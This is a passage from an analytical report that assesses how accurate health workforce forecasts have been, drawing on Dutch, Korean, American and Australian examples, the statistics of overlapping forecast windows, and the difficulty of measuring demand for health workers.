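Nearly all the short series used the productivity assumption that gives small errors, and most of the long ones did not, so the table mixes the effect of that assumption with the effect of the horizon. Jeong's figures allow a rough separation. Six series from the 1990s assumed current practice, ran for 14 to 19 years and had an average error of 20.0%. The 69 later series that assumed current practice, most of them five years long or less, had an average error of 16.6%. The much longer series therefore did only slightly worse.

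Six series are too few to support a firm conclusion. The error of a long series is also an average over several target years, some of them close to launch, so neither 78.4% nor 20.0% is the error at 16 to 20 years.

All 68 short series, 65% of the sample, come from two studies with the same lead researcher. The larger study supplies 48 series, each with only one forecast that Jeong could check, at most three years after its 2014 launch. An average over all 105 series therefore mainly reflects the accuracy of one researcher's short-range forecasts. The same problem affects the finding that forecasts from shorter base periods were more accurate, and Jeong warns against attributing that result to the base period alone.

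### American health jobs

BLS has evaluated several rounds of its own forecasts. In the latest, for 2014 to 2024, employment grew about twice as fast as BLS had forecast, which BLS attributes to the recovery from the 2008–9 recession and later from the pandemic. But its forecast of healthcare practitioners' share of all jobs was off by only 0.04 percentage points, far less than the constant-share rule.

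The number of jobs was much further off. The table sets the BLS forecast beside the figures in BLS's *Employment by major occupational group*.

| | 2014 | Forecast for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 8.24 million | 9.58 million | 10.07 million |
| All workers | 150.5 million | 160.3 million | 170.0 million |
| Practitioners' share | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.9% |

BLS's forecast of practitioners' share of employment was off by 0.04 percentage points, or about 68,000 jobs in a workforce of 170 million. Its forecast of the number of practitioners was too low by about 480,000, seven times as many, which is an error of 4.8% in the level and 26% in the growth. The share error is smaller because BLS underestimated the rest of the economy to a similar degree. A jobseeker can use the share to see which occupations will expand relative to others, but a government that has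 to fund training places needs the number.

The comparison is approximate because BLS changed its classification of occupations in 2018. BLS converted the figures to make them comparable for its evaluation. Its share scores imply about 10.2 million practitioners under the old classification, which would make the forecast about 6% too low.

BLS did badly on healthcare support workers, and the constant-share rule predicted their share of employment much better. BLS had forecast that this group would grow faster than any other, by 23% to 5.21 million. The published totals can't be compared directly, because the 2024 figure includes jobs that BLS counted elsewhere in 2014. Working back from the scores gives growth of about 12%, in line with the whole economy, to roughly 4.75 million. The forecast was therefore about 10% too high, even though BLS had underestimated total employment.

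The previous round, for 2012 to 2022, shows the same pattern. BLS had a smaller error than the constant-share rule for practitioners (0.21 points versus 0.31) but a larger one for support workers (0.38 versus 0.14). The two rounds share eight years, so the earlier one adds less evidence than a separate decade would.

BLS also scores whole industries, by the number of jobs and against its straight-line benchmark. The results for health care and social assistance, the sector that includes hospitals, clinics and care homes, are as follows:

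| Target year | Actual jobs | BLS forecast | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20.56 million | 21.97 million (7% too high) | 20.57 million (almost exact) |
| 2024 | 22.53 million | 21.85 million (3.0% too low) | 21.73 million (3.6% too low) |

BLS's forecast for 2024 was lower than the one it had made two years earlier for 2022, and the sector then grew faster than the lower forecast. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* shows that its 2024 forecast was slightly more accurate than a naive straight-line forecast. For 2022, BLS reports that the naive forecast was far more accurate. BLS did better in earlier rounds. For the target years 2014, 2016 and 2018, it reports errors in the sector's growth rate of 0.26, 0.06 and 0.06 points, compared with 0.36, 0.48 and 1.40 for the naive forecast.

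A forecast can also overestimate a sector's share of jobs while underestimating its number of jobs. BLS forecast that health care and social assistance would have 14.7% of jobs in 2024. The actual share was 14.2%, according to BLS figures, but the sector had 675,000 more jobs than forecast.

BLS has not scored every round. It skipped the 2010–20 forecast because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data, and its *Projections Evaluations Homepage* notes that it did not evaluate the labour force and macroeconomic projections for 2014–24. These decisions are understandable, but they may make the published record look better. BLS forecasts are also unusual in having no rival forecasts to compare them with, and *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) notes that this made the forecast for 2000 difficult to judge.

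BLS forecasts how many people will have jobs, not how many health workers the country will need, so its accuracy scores can't be used to judge whether a forecast of shortage was right.

### American physicians in 2020

Forte's comparison covers forecasts that warned of shortages. Half of the published ranges included the estimated supply for 2020. Of the rest, some were too high and one was too low.

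Most of these forecasts were short-range, so the figure of half does not measure how accurate long-range forecasts are. Of the ten sources Forte lists, seven started from data for 2014 or later, so they looked at most six years ahead. The last started from 2019 data and appeared in 2021, after the year it was forecasting, 2020. Only the three reports from 2005, 2006 and 2008 looked about as far ahead as it takes to train a doctor, and the earlier forecasts missed by more.

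The benchmark used to judge the forecasts is also uncertain. Forte had to convert HRSA's 2022 figures from its 40-hour FTE to one based on average working hours. The 2005 forecast included physicians who do not treat patients, while all the others excluded them, so part of its error may come from a difference in definition.

Forte wrote the comparison as a fellow of the AAMC's research institute, and the AAMC published it. The AAMC also published eight of the ten forecasts, and its member schools stand to gain from public spending on training. Forte acknowledges that past projections "have not been precisely accurate", and wrote the paper to argue for better models. But the paper compares only supply, and the AAMC's public argument is about shortages, which also depend on demand, so an accurate supply forecast would not show that the predicted shortage was real.

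### Forecasts still waiting for a check

Australia should now offer the best test. In 2012, Health Workforce Australia, then the national planning agency, published *Health Workforce 2025*, with projections for doctors, nurses and midwives up to 2025. If trends continued, the country would be short of about 2,700 doctors and almost 110,000 nurses in 2025, according to *How evidence-based workforce planning in Australia is informing policy development* (Crettenden, McCarty and colleagues, 2014). The target year has passed, but no published comparison of these projections with 2025 data appears to exist.

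One reason may be that the agency has closed. The Australian Medical Association is calling for an independent planning body to be re-established. The government's current model, described in the Australian Department of Health's *Whole of Medical Workforce Supply and Demand Study*, runs from 2024 to 2048.

A check would also be harder than it sounds. The planners published several scenarios for doctors:

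| Scenario | Gap in 2025 (doctors) |
|---|---|
| Current trends continue | +2,700 |
| Productivity gains cut demand by 5% | −2,800 |
| Low demand | −18,700 |
| High demand | +26,000 |
| Immigration falls by half | +9,300 |

The 5% cut in demand changes the gap by 5,500 doctors, which implies a total demand of about 110,000. The projected shortage of 2,700 is therefore about 2.5% of demand, less than the Dutch model's typical error five years ahead. Crettenden and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions. The scenarios span 44,700 doctors, so almost any outcome in 2025 would fall within their range.

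The nursing projection depended heavily on an assumption about the rate at which nurses would leave work. Australian nurses had been leaving at unusually low rates in 2007 and 2008, probably because the financial climate had reduced their retirement savings. The planners assumed that exit rates would stay low until 2012 and return to the higher rates of 2001 to 2006 by 2016. Of the reforms they modelled, keeping exit rates low reduced the shortage most. An analyst checking the projection of 110,000 would first have to find out how exit rates had actually changed.

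The assumption about the starting year also makes the forecasts hard to check. The planners assumed that supply and demand were balanced at the start, which stakeholders told them was unrealistic. For the later projections of medical specialties, they rated the existing shortage green, orange or red. General practice, which had 26,389 doctors in 2009, was rated red, and the planners projected that by 2025 supply would improve by only 57 doctors relative to demand. *Specialist doctor shortfall projected to widen*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), the GPs' professional body, puts the shortage in 2025 at about 3,620 full-time GPs. The projection may have failed, but it is equally possible that it was right and Australia was already 3,600 GPs short in 2009, because the red rating did not specify the size of the shortage.

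Some researchers check a forecast's assumptions before its target year. In 2020, American forecasters projected a surplus of 7,845 emergency physicians by 2030. Chaudhary and Agrawal (2026), in *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability*, compared this forecast with data up to 2025. The forecast assumed that 3% of emergency physicians would leave each year. The observed rate was 5.3% to 5.7%, or 3.8% to 4.9% excluding those who later returned. Raising the assumed rate by one percentage point reduces the projected surplus to 2,486. If each further point had the same effect, the rates excluding returning physicians would give a result between a surplus of about 3,600 and a shortage of about 2,300.

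Chaudhary and Agrawal are less convincing about demand. They argue that the forecast underestimated demand because the pandemic had emptied emergency departments in 2020. But they also report that the forecasters expected visits to rise by 11% from their 2018 level, and visits in 2022 were still below the 2019 level. Patients were sicker, and critical care rose from 7.9% to 11.0% of visits, which may have increased the work per visit. Two of the forecast's assumptions therefore appear wrong in directions that partly cancel, and the surplus in 2030 could still be close to the forecast.

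### What the results have in common

Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they look. The Dutch backtest shows this most clearly, and the French forecast of 1992 and the American physician forecasts fit the same pattern. The Korean results are weaker evidence because the long series used a different staffing assumption from the short ones.

Supply forecasts often err because they assume the wrong exit rates. Dutch GPs and Australian doctors stayed longer than forecasters expected, while American emergency physicians left sooner. Within one forecast, the errors persist in the same direction for years, but the direction differs between workforces, so planners can't correct for them with a general rule. In demand forecasts, the assumed staffing standard can matter more than all the changes the forecaster expects. Population growth can also cause errors. The Israeli forecasts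 of 2005 were too low partly because the population grew faster than expected.

Governments use the forecast gap between supply and demand to decide how many people to train, but none of these researchers checked that forecast against a measured gap.

The forecasters' error percentages are not a sound basis for ranking them. The Dutch error at 15 years was 12.1% and the Korean error was 34.8%, but the Dutch model used the actual training intake, which the Korean forecasters did not have. The Korean forecasters were also trying to forecast a different thing, and 30 of their 105 series used staffing standards that hospitals did not meet. Van Greuningen and colleagues weighted their average error by workforce size, and Jeong did not. The error of a single forecast also varies with the measure used. BLS's forecast for healthcare practitioners was off by 0.04 points when measured by share, 4.8%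 by level and 26% by growth.

The results would be easier to compare if each forecast were tested against a naive benchmark for the same workforce and horizon. Among the publishers of these results, only BLS does this routinely. Without a benchmark, readers can't tell from the Dutch figures whether a 12.1% error at 15 years is smaller than the error from assuming that the number of GPs would stay the same.

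## How many tests can a few decades of data supply?

The Dutch backtest produced 42 errors for forecasts made 15 years ahead, but these provide about as much information as one or two independent tests. Forecasts made in neighbouring years cover nearly the same period, so their errors largely repeat one another.

### Forecasts that share a future

Call the years between a forecast's launch and its target its *window*. A forecast launched in 1983 for 1998 has to get 15 yearly changes right, from 1984 to 1998. A forecast launched in 1984 covers 1985 to 1999. The two share 14 of their 15 years, so if GPs retire later than expected in those years, both forecasts will be too low. Suppose each year brings a surprise of typical size that has nothing to do with the surprises of other years. The errors of two forecasts with horizon h, launched k years apart, then have a correlation of

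correlation = (h − k) / h

Two 15-year forecasts launched one year apart have 14 of their 15 years in common, an overlap of 0.93. The overlap is still 0.67 when the launches are five years apart, and it reaches zero only when they are 15 years apart.

Van Greuningen and colleagues tested 15-year forecasts with launch years from 1983 to 1996 and target years from 1998 to 2011. The whole span is 28 years, only 1.9 times the length of one forecast window, so the 13 launch years after 1983 together add less than one window of new data. All 14 windows include 1997 and 1998, so an unusual number of retirements in those two years would have affected the error of every forecast.

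The *effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the number of independent errors whose average would be as uncertain as the average of the overlapping ones. It equals the square of the number of forecasts divided by the sum of all their correlations, including each forecast's correlation with itself. For 14 forecasts at 15 years, it is 196 / 135, or about 1.4.

| Horizon | Years spanned | Windows that fit without overlap | Effective number of tests |
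|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1993–2011 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 years | 1988–2011 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 15 years | 1983–2011 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

These figures are generous because they rest on the assumption that each year's surprise is independent of the last. The Dutch errors came mostly from a lasting change in when GPs stopped work, so errors are related even between forecast windows that do not overlap. The three base periods give three forecasts for each target year, but this does not triple the evidence, because all three start from the same number of GPs and are compared with the same outcome. The Dutch register covers every GP, so sampling error is negligible, but it still provides only one history to test forecasts against.

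The Dutch study's significance tests are unreliable because they treat related errors as independent. Van Greuningen and colleagues used rank tests, which order all the errors by size and calculate how often chance would separate the groups at least as clearly. The p-value was 0.0001 for the comparison of the three horizons and 0.0004 for the three base periods. These tests counted 42 independent errors per group. If the 5-year forecasts supplied only three independent errors and the 15-year forecasts two, the five errors could be divided into groups of three and two in ten ways. Only two of those would put all the errors in one group above all those in the other, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 0.2.

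The finding that errors grow with the horizon still holds, because compounding produces this pattern in almost any model. The finding that short base periods give more accurate forecasts lacks that support and depends on one episode, in which Dutch GPs began to work longer. The 126 forecasts behind it are therefore closer to a single observation than to 126 independent ones.

### How long it takes to check a range

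The shortage of independent windows is a bigger problem for a planner who wants to check a forecaster's ranges. After 30 years the planner has two independent windows, so suppose a forecaster passes if both ranges contain the outcome. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time would still pass 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A forecaster whose ranges contain it 80% of the time, as they should, would fail 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

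Two misses would be more informative, because a sound forecaster would miss twice only 4% of the time. A short record can therefore discredit a forecaster but do little to confirm that one is sound.

The table shows how the two mistakes become less likely as the number of windows grows. In each row, the planner sets a pass mark, which is the number of forecast ranges that must contain the outcome.

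| Independent windows | Years needed at a 15-year horizon | Pass mark | Sound 80% forecaster fails | 50% forecaster passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 36% | 25% |
| 5 | 75 | 4 | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 150 | 7 | 12% | 17% |
| 15 | 225 | 10 | 6% | 15% |

Telling the two forecasters apart fairly reliably takes about fifteen windows, and a record that long ending in 2026 would have to begin in 1801. The usual research standard, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of catching a real fault, takes 17 windows, or 255 years. Only gross overconfidence can be detected much sooner. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome just 20% of the time, a test that requires them to contain it in at least three of five windows has about a 6% chance of passing that forecaster and about a 6% chance of failing a well-calibrated one, but five windows still take 75 years.

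Interval scores extract somewhat more from each outcome than a count of hits and misses does, but they don't create more outcomes.

### What econometricians do with short records

Economists who forecast growth or inflation decades ahead have the same problem and have worked out more of its consequences. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, call a forecast long-run when its horizon is large relative to the data behind it. Their example is a 32-year forecast from 67 years of data, where the horizon is about half as long as the data. Dutch planners forecast 15 years ahead from 15 years of data, so their horizon is as long as their data.

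The ratio matters because how wide a forecast range should be depends on whether a growth rate returns to a stable average or wanders away from it. Forecasters can tell which only if the record is long enough for the rate to have left its average and come back several times. Müller and Watson therefore reduce the data to about a dozen numbers that describe its slow movements, and build ranges meant to keep their stated coverage in either case. For average US inflation from 2014 to 2039, a model that assumes a stable average gives a 90% range of 1.4% to 5.7% a year. Their range is −2.6% to 6.8%, more than twice as wide. For growth in GDP per person, the lower limit falls from 0.9% to −0.3%. Workforce modellers face the same problem with exit rates. Fifteen years of Dutch data were not enough to tell whether GPs had permanently changed their retirement age.

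Müller and Watson judged national economic data too scarce to test their method properly, so they tested it on a shorter timescale with the same ratio of past data to forecast length. They used 260 days of share prices to forecast the next 130 days and repeated this through almost 90 years of trading, which gave 23,145 forecasts, equivalent to 178 without overlap. In a similar test on interest rates, the 90% ranges from the stable-average model contained the outcome only 24% of the time, against 85% for the ranges from their own method. This is good evidence that a wrong assumption about persistence makes a forecast range unreliable, but weaker evidence about doctors, because applying it to them assumes that a workforce behaves over decades as financial markets do over months.

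Neither approach protects against a sudden change in the trend. Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, expect simple trend curves to dominate long-range forecasts and the trends to break at unknown dates, so every such forecast eventually fails. They also checked GDP forecasts 10 and 15 years ahead and found that the outcome almost always fell inside the 90% range. That is encouraging, but one calm period can produce a long run of successes when forecasts overlap.

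The broadest test uses about 150 years of data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) collected 136 series on ten economic variables, each covering 7 to 18 countries. They used the first 48 years to fit each model, then moved the start of the forecast forward a year at a time. For GDP growth, this gave 93 ten-year forecasts per country, but at most ten that did not overlap. There were four at 25 years and two at 50, and there would be six at 15. They tested 68% ranges because outcomes outside a 90% range are too rare to count in so short a record.

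Their results at 10 and 25 years are better than a sceptic would expect. For variables that tend to return to an average, a simple model in which part of each year's deviation carries over to the next had these coverage rates:

| Horizon | Median coverage (target 68%) | Middle half of series |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% | 61–80% |
| 25 years | 66% | 53–78% |
| 50 years | 54% | 28–80% |

Some of the spread in coverage rates is luck, since a series with only four independent windows will often show a rate well away from the true one. Lunsford and West conclude that usable models exist for horizons of 10 to 25 years but that none works at 50. They also found that variables that wander, such as interest rates, need a different model. This is somewhat reassuring for health planners, but the Dutch GP data used in the backtest go back only to 1968, and few workforce modellers will have data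 going back even that far.

### Does it help to combine countries or professions?

Van Greuningen and colleagues report that thirteen European countries plan with models. If each had two windows, together they would supply 26 tests. Those tests would be independent only if forecasts in different countries missed for unrelated reasons, and a recession or a pandemic affects all of the countries at once.

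The standard formula for n forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between countries is 0.1, thirteen countries supply about six independent tests per window. At 0.3 they supply 2.8, and at 0.5 they supply 1.9. Adding countries soon stops helping, because the effective number of tests can never exceed one divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, even a hundred countries would supply only 3.3 tests per window. Over thirty years, thirteen countries at that correlation would supply between five and six tests, compared with two from a single country.

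The published checks do not show how strongly errors in health workforce forecasts are correlated across countries. Forecasters misjudged exit rates in opposite directions in different countries, which suggests some of the errors are local. Demand may be more alike across countries because new drugs and epidemics cross borders.

Combining professions within one country is easier than combining countries. The Dutch planners use one model for every medical and allied profession, so they could backtest all of them, although there is less data for most of them than for GPs. But those professions share a pension system, an economy and a ministry, so their forecast errors are likely to be more correlated than those of different countries.

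Pooling forecasts from several countries also changes the question, from how accurate one country's model is to how far such forecasts usually miss. A minister who relies on the pooled record has to assume that their own country's model is typical. But countries use their forecasts differently. Dutch planners adjust intake into specialised training, while Belgian planners adjust intake into medical school.

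### The measure changes before the result arrives

Even a completed window may not give a clean test, because a statistical agency can revise the past. In the United States, the actuaries of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, publish a projection of national health spending almost every year. Getzen (2016), in *Accuracy of Long-Range Actuarial Projections of Health Care Costs*, compared 17 sets of these projections with the figures CMS reported in 2012. The one from March 2001 looks remarkably good at first:

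| | Projection of 2001 | Figure reported in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1999, the launch year | $1,211 billion | $1,287 billion |
| Spending in 2010 | $2,637 billion | $2,594 billion |
| Yearly growth, 2000 to 2010 | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Health share of GDP in 2010 | 15.9% | 17.9% |

The projected total for 2010 was within 2% of the outcome because a low starting point offset a growth rate that was too high. CMS had since raised its figure for 1999, the launch year, partly by changing what counts as health spending. The projected share of GDP, which Getzen considers the more useful measure, was 11% too low. Across all 17 sets, the average difference between the old and revised launch-year figures was 5.5% for the projections up to 1995 and 3.8% for the later ones. Workforce statistics have the same weakness, as the changes to BLS's occupational classification showed.

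The model changes as well. CMS's *Accuracy Analysis of the Short-Term (11-Year) National Health Expenditure Projections* explains that CMS staff review every equation each year and the current framework dates only from 1999. By the time a ten-year projection can be scored, its model has been through about ten reviews. The newest projections, on CMS's *Projected* page, start from 2024 and run to 2034. If they score well in the late 2030s, that will be evidence of the accuracy of a model that CMS has probably stopped using.

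### Fields with longer records

Workforce planners could try to learn from fields that have been forecasting for longer. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, searched for systematic checks of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. It commissioned a follow-up, which was also hard to learn from. Three fields still have records worth comparing.

Getzen, whose work the Society of Actuaries partly funded, found that the health spending projections missed the yearly growth rate by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, whether over one, two or ten years. An error of that size compounds to between 5% and 10% after ten years and would reach 8% to 16% after fifteen. The Dutch supply error of 12.1% is in the middle of the fifteen-year range.

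The actuaries changed their method in the late 1990s to give more weight to the wider economy. Their average ten-year error in the growth of health's share of GDP then fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year. Getzen is cautious about the improvement because it is based on only three ten-year periods, which overlap and all include the recession that began in 2007. Later data support this caution. The projections published from 2001 to 2009 put growth in health's share of GDP at about 2% a year. According to Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025), the share rose from 17.2% in 2010 to 17.5% in 2019, or only 0.2% a year. Errors were probably much larger for the projections whose ten years fell mostly in the 2010s.

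The choice of target year matters just as much. The share jumped to 19.5% in 2020 and fell back to 17.3% by 2022. A forecast of 17.3% would have been more than two points too low for 2020 and exactly right for 2022.

CMS's own analysis covers nine sets of projections from 1997 onwards, but only their first two years, because no set had yet reached its final year. The average error in spending growth was 0.7 percentage points in the first year and 0.4 in the second. For prescription drugs alone, it was 2.7 and 3.2 points. Forecasts for a single medical specialty are likewise likely to have larger errors than forecasts for all doctors, because the errors have less chance to cancel.

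Demographers have published forecasts for long enough to test whether their accuracy improves with experience. Keilman (2008), in *European Demographic Forecasts Have Not Become More Accurate*, found no improvement in the accuracy of official forecasts in 14 European countries over 25 years, despite richer data and better methods. This suggests that a more detailed health workforce model may not be more accurate.

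Bulatao reports that eleven forecasts made since 1957 missed the world population of 2000 by an average of only 2.6%. But all eleven were checked against the same year, and errors for different regions can cancel out in a world total. Our World in Data gives the example of an overestimate for Asia offsetting an underestimate for Europe. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) warns of larger errors for single countries and age groups. In industrialised countries, Keilman (1998) found 15-year forecasts that were up to 30% too high for children under five and 15% or more too low for women over 85. Keilman concluded that such forecasts were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years, which is roughly the time it takes to train a doctor.

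Errors in these age groups feed directly into forecasts of demand for paediatricians and geriatric nurses. However, CEPAR, an Australian centre for research on population ageing, calculates a "shelf life" of at least 20 years for forecasts of the number of Australians aged 55 and over, meaning that at least 80% of past errors stayed within 5% over that period. This figure comes from running one model on past data, so it leaves out the errors of judgement that Keilman's published forecasts include. It still suggests that the number of older patients is among the safer inputs to a workforce forecast, and that the care each of them will use is harder to predict.

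Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose events that were neither very rare nor common, with a rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years, so that forecasters could show skill.

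Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy fell faster with time. Asking about many countries at once gave the study more outcomes than a single national forecast, and workforce researchers could do the same by collecting separate forecasts for many professions on the same day. It did not add independent periods of history, since the 25-year windows from 1988 and 1997 overlap by 16 years. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, a rushed schedule and a flawed probability scale among the study's faults.

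They also recalculated the scores for events that nearly happened or might have happened. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger. A single nuclear war during the 25 years would have eliminated that lead, which was the study's main finding.

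## Why can the demand for health workers not be measured directly?

Analysts can check only the supply side of a shortage forecast, however many years of data they have. Registers and surveys count the doctors and nurses a country has, but nobody counts the ones that patients and hospitals wanted and could not get. Statistics on care delivered and staff employed do not measure demand directly, because both depend on how many workers were available.

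### What employment figures reveal

Suppose hospitals want to employ 120 nurses but only 100 are available. The statistics will show 100 nurses at work. If 120 nurses are available and hospitals want only 100, the statistics will again show 100. In general,

employment ≤ the smaller of supply and demand

Employment can fall below both, because some posts stay empty in one town while nurses look for work in another.

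An analyst who scores a demand forecast against employment is therefore partly scoring it against supply. In the country that wanted 120 nurses and had 100, a demand forecast of 120 was exactly right but looks 20% too high, while a forecast of 100 looks perfect. If a shortage lasts for years, good forecasts of demand will look too high every time.

Jeong used employment to measure actual demand for Korean nurses, but acknowledges that employment reflects demand only when supply exceeds demand. Supply also depends on what employers offer, because some inactive nurses would presumably return for better pay or shorter shifts. In 2020, 27.2% of South Korea's 391,493 nurses, or about 106,000, were inactive.

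Economists call this the *identification problem*. In their terms, demand and supply are both curves that depend on the wage, w:

demand = a − b × w

supply = c + d × w

If the market settles where the supply and demand curves cross, each year's data give one wage and one number of workers, which are not enough to determine the curves' four unknowns, a, b, c and d. More years of data don't solve the problem, because both curves move. If employment rises by 5% while pay stays the same, demand may have grown by 5% along with supply. But if the government holds pay down, demand may have grown by 20%, with employers unable to find enough staff.

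A researcher can trace the demand curve only when something changes supply without changing demand. Suppose many nurses decided to work fewer hours for family reasons. The resulting changes in pay and employment would show how employers respond to scarcity. Such events are hard to find, since a recession or a pandemic changes supply and demand at once.

HRSA's Health Workforce Simulation Model avoids supply and demand curves by leaving out wages. *HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025), the agency's documentation of the model, acknowledges that a growing shortage would presumably raise pay, attract more workers and reduce the amount of care that payers buy. Market forces would therefore shrink a severe gap, although slowly, because training takes years. A projected shortage of 200,000 physicians is a shortage at today's pay and prices. Even if every assumption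 about patients and doctors were correct, nobody could count 200,000 missing physicians in the target year, because some of the gap would have closed through what look like ordinary changes in pay and use of care.

### Why the use of care is not a clean measure either

Most forecasters derive demand from the use of care, which is easier to observe. However, the number of workers affects use in at least three ways.

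Doctors advise patients on how much care to have, and many doctors earn more when patients accept more of it. Economists use the term *supplier-induced demand* for care that patients would not choose if they knew what the doctor knows, and they disagree about how common it is. If it is common, additional doctors create some of the demand for their own services, and a surplus of doctors will look in the data like a population that needs many visits.

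Visit records understate demand when people have unmet need, because a person who cannot get an appointment leaves no record of a visit. HRSA tries to correct for this in behavioural health, which covers mental illness and addiction. One scenario raises demand by 10.2% to account for unmet need among adults with a mental illness and adolescents with major depression. Another also includes substance abuse and raises demand by 19.1%. Both estimates come from the same survey, and the amount of unmet need nearly doubles when HRSA counts more conditions.

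The mix of available staff also affects how much each kind of health worker is used. American general surgeons do 13.1% more work per Medicare patient in rural areas than in cities because rural areas have few specialist surgeons. HRSA (2025) calculated this difference from claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and added 910 FTE to rural demand to account for it. This is reasonable if the specialists will never arrive, but it counts a shortage of specialist surgeons as demand for general surgeons.

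Productivity creates a further difficulty because staff work differently when they are scarce. Suppose 100 doctors normally deliver 1,000 visits each. When patients want 110,000 visits, the doctors shorten their appointments and deliver 108,000. A modeller who divides visits by doctors gets 1,080 visits per doctor and concludes that 100 doctors are enough, so the estimate shows no shortage. If use later rises to 120,000 visits, the modeller will ask for 111 doctors, although the country would need 120 to return to appointments of normal length.

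Longer hours also hide a shortage. HRSA calculates FTEs from hours worked, so doctors who work overtime to cover for missing colleagues raise the measured supply. Where HRSA sets demand equal to supply, their overtime raises measured demand by the same amount. Staff also cover for other professions, as in HRSA's example of nurses who draw blood because a hospital is short of phlebotomists. Part of the apparent demand for nurses is then demand for phlebotomists.

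### Proxies for a shortage

Since forecasters can't observe demand, they look for signs that it exceeds supply.

| Proxy | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Posts that employers have funded and not filled | Posts that employers never funded or have deleted |
| Waiting times | Patients who have asked for care and not yet received it | People who do not join the queue |
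| Capacity surveys | Practices that turn patients away or have room for more | Differences in what respondents regard as full |
| Wages | Employers competing for scarce staff | Shortages where governments or insurers fix the price |
| Shortage areas | Places with very few doctors per head | Surpluses elsewhere |

Vacancies are the most direct sign of unmet demand, and HRSA uses vacancy data from hospitals and academic institutions to estimate the present shortage of nurses. But any workforce has some vacancies. If 15% of the nurses in a hospital with 1,000 posts leave each year and the hospital takes three months to replace each one, about 38 posts (3.8%) will be empty at any time, even if every advertisement finds a good candidate. A forecaster should subtract this normal level before calling the rest a shortage. A hospital with no money can also cut its vacancies to zero by abolishing the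 posts.

Waiting times are easy to misread because a queue is the sum of past imbalances between demand and capacity. A clinic that treats 1,000 patients a month and has 3,000 waiting has a three-month wait. If 1,000 new patients join each month, the wait stays at three months, although the clinic has enough staff for current demand and needs only a temporary effort to clear the backlog. If 1,100 join each month, the wait grows by about five weeks a year. Growth in the wait is therefore a better indicator of the yearly shortage than its length. Even a stable wait is ambiguous, since it may be stable only because it discourages people from joining the queue.

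Capacity surveys ask health workers about their own capacity. The American Physical Therapy Association, for example, has added capacity questions to its member survey, and HRSA bases its estimate of the physical therapist shortage on such surveys. Unlike vacancy counts, these surveys can detect spare capacity as well as shortage. Their weakness is that respondents belong to a profession that may gain or lose from the results.

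Rising pay should be a good sign of scarcity, but pay in American medicine is hard to interpret. Family physicians earned an average of $281,000 in 2024 and orthopaedic surgeons $564,000, according to HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* (2025). Yet HRSA projects a much larger relative shortage of family physicians than of orthopaedic surgeons. Pay levels are weaker evidence of scarcity than pay growth, because they also reflect surgeons' longer training. Still, if patients and insurers wanted many more family physicians at current prices, they would probably bid those prices up. Either the prices that insurers set prevent this, or part of the projected shortage is need rather than demand.

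For several allied health and long-term care occupations, including nursing assistants and radiation therapists, HRSA estimates the shortage partly from employment trends between 2019 and 2024. But a fall in employment may mean either that fewer people want the job or that fewer employers offer it.

No single proxy is enough to establish whether a shortage exists. Several together can be persuasive, because lengthening waits, more vacancies and faster pay growth in the same profession are hard to explain without a shortage. They are less useful for estimating the size of the shortage, which a model requires.

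### Three definitions of the required number

The Robert Graham Center, a research institute of the American Academy of Family Physicians, forecast the number of American family physicians in 2020 in three ways (Green, Dodoo and colleagues, 2004, *The Physician Workforce of the United States*). All three forecasts started from 93,837 family physicians and general practitioners in 2004, and the results were 150,989, 129,081 and 95,600.

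The highest figure comes from a supply and demand model. Green and colleagues assumed that supply equals demand by the end of each period. They estimated supply mainly from the state of the economy three years earlier, and demand mainly from population. They then tested both estimates against the number of physicians at work from 2000 to 2004. The supply estimates accounted for 95% to 99% of that number and the demand estimates for 97% to 100%. Both fit well because they describe the same observed series, so the fit is no evidence that the model can separate demand from supply. The results also vary widely with the inputs. The model gave 190,000 physicians in 2020 with faster economic growth, and 126,004 with the adjustment factors cut by a third.

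Green and colleagues calculated the middle figure, 129,081, by extending the growth from 2000 to 2004, about 2% a year. According to *Excess, Shortage, or Sufficient Physician Workforce* (Dodoo, Phillips and colleagues, 2005), it is lower than the market figure because the trend method keeps training places and policies as they are, while the market model lets training places increase with economic growth.

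The lowest figure, 95,600, is an estimate of need. It starts from the time a patient requires in a year: 45 minutes of prevention, 50 minutes of office visits, and 25 minutes for emails and for care in hospital or at home. That makes two hours. A family physician works about 2,400 hours a year and can therefore look after 1,200 people. Family physicians cared for 34.1% of the population, so

number needed = population × 0.341 / 1,200

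Green and colleagues had no representative data for the 25 minutes, so they guessed. Doubling that figure would raise the number of family physicians needed in 2020 to about 115,500. Giving every American a family physician, rather than only the 34.1% who had one, would raise it to about 280,000. They noted that forecasters could defend any list size between 600 and 6,000 patients.

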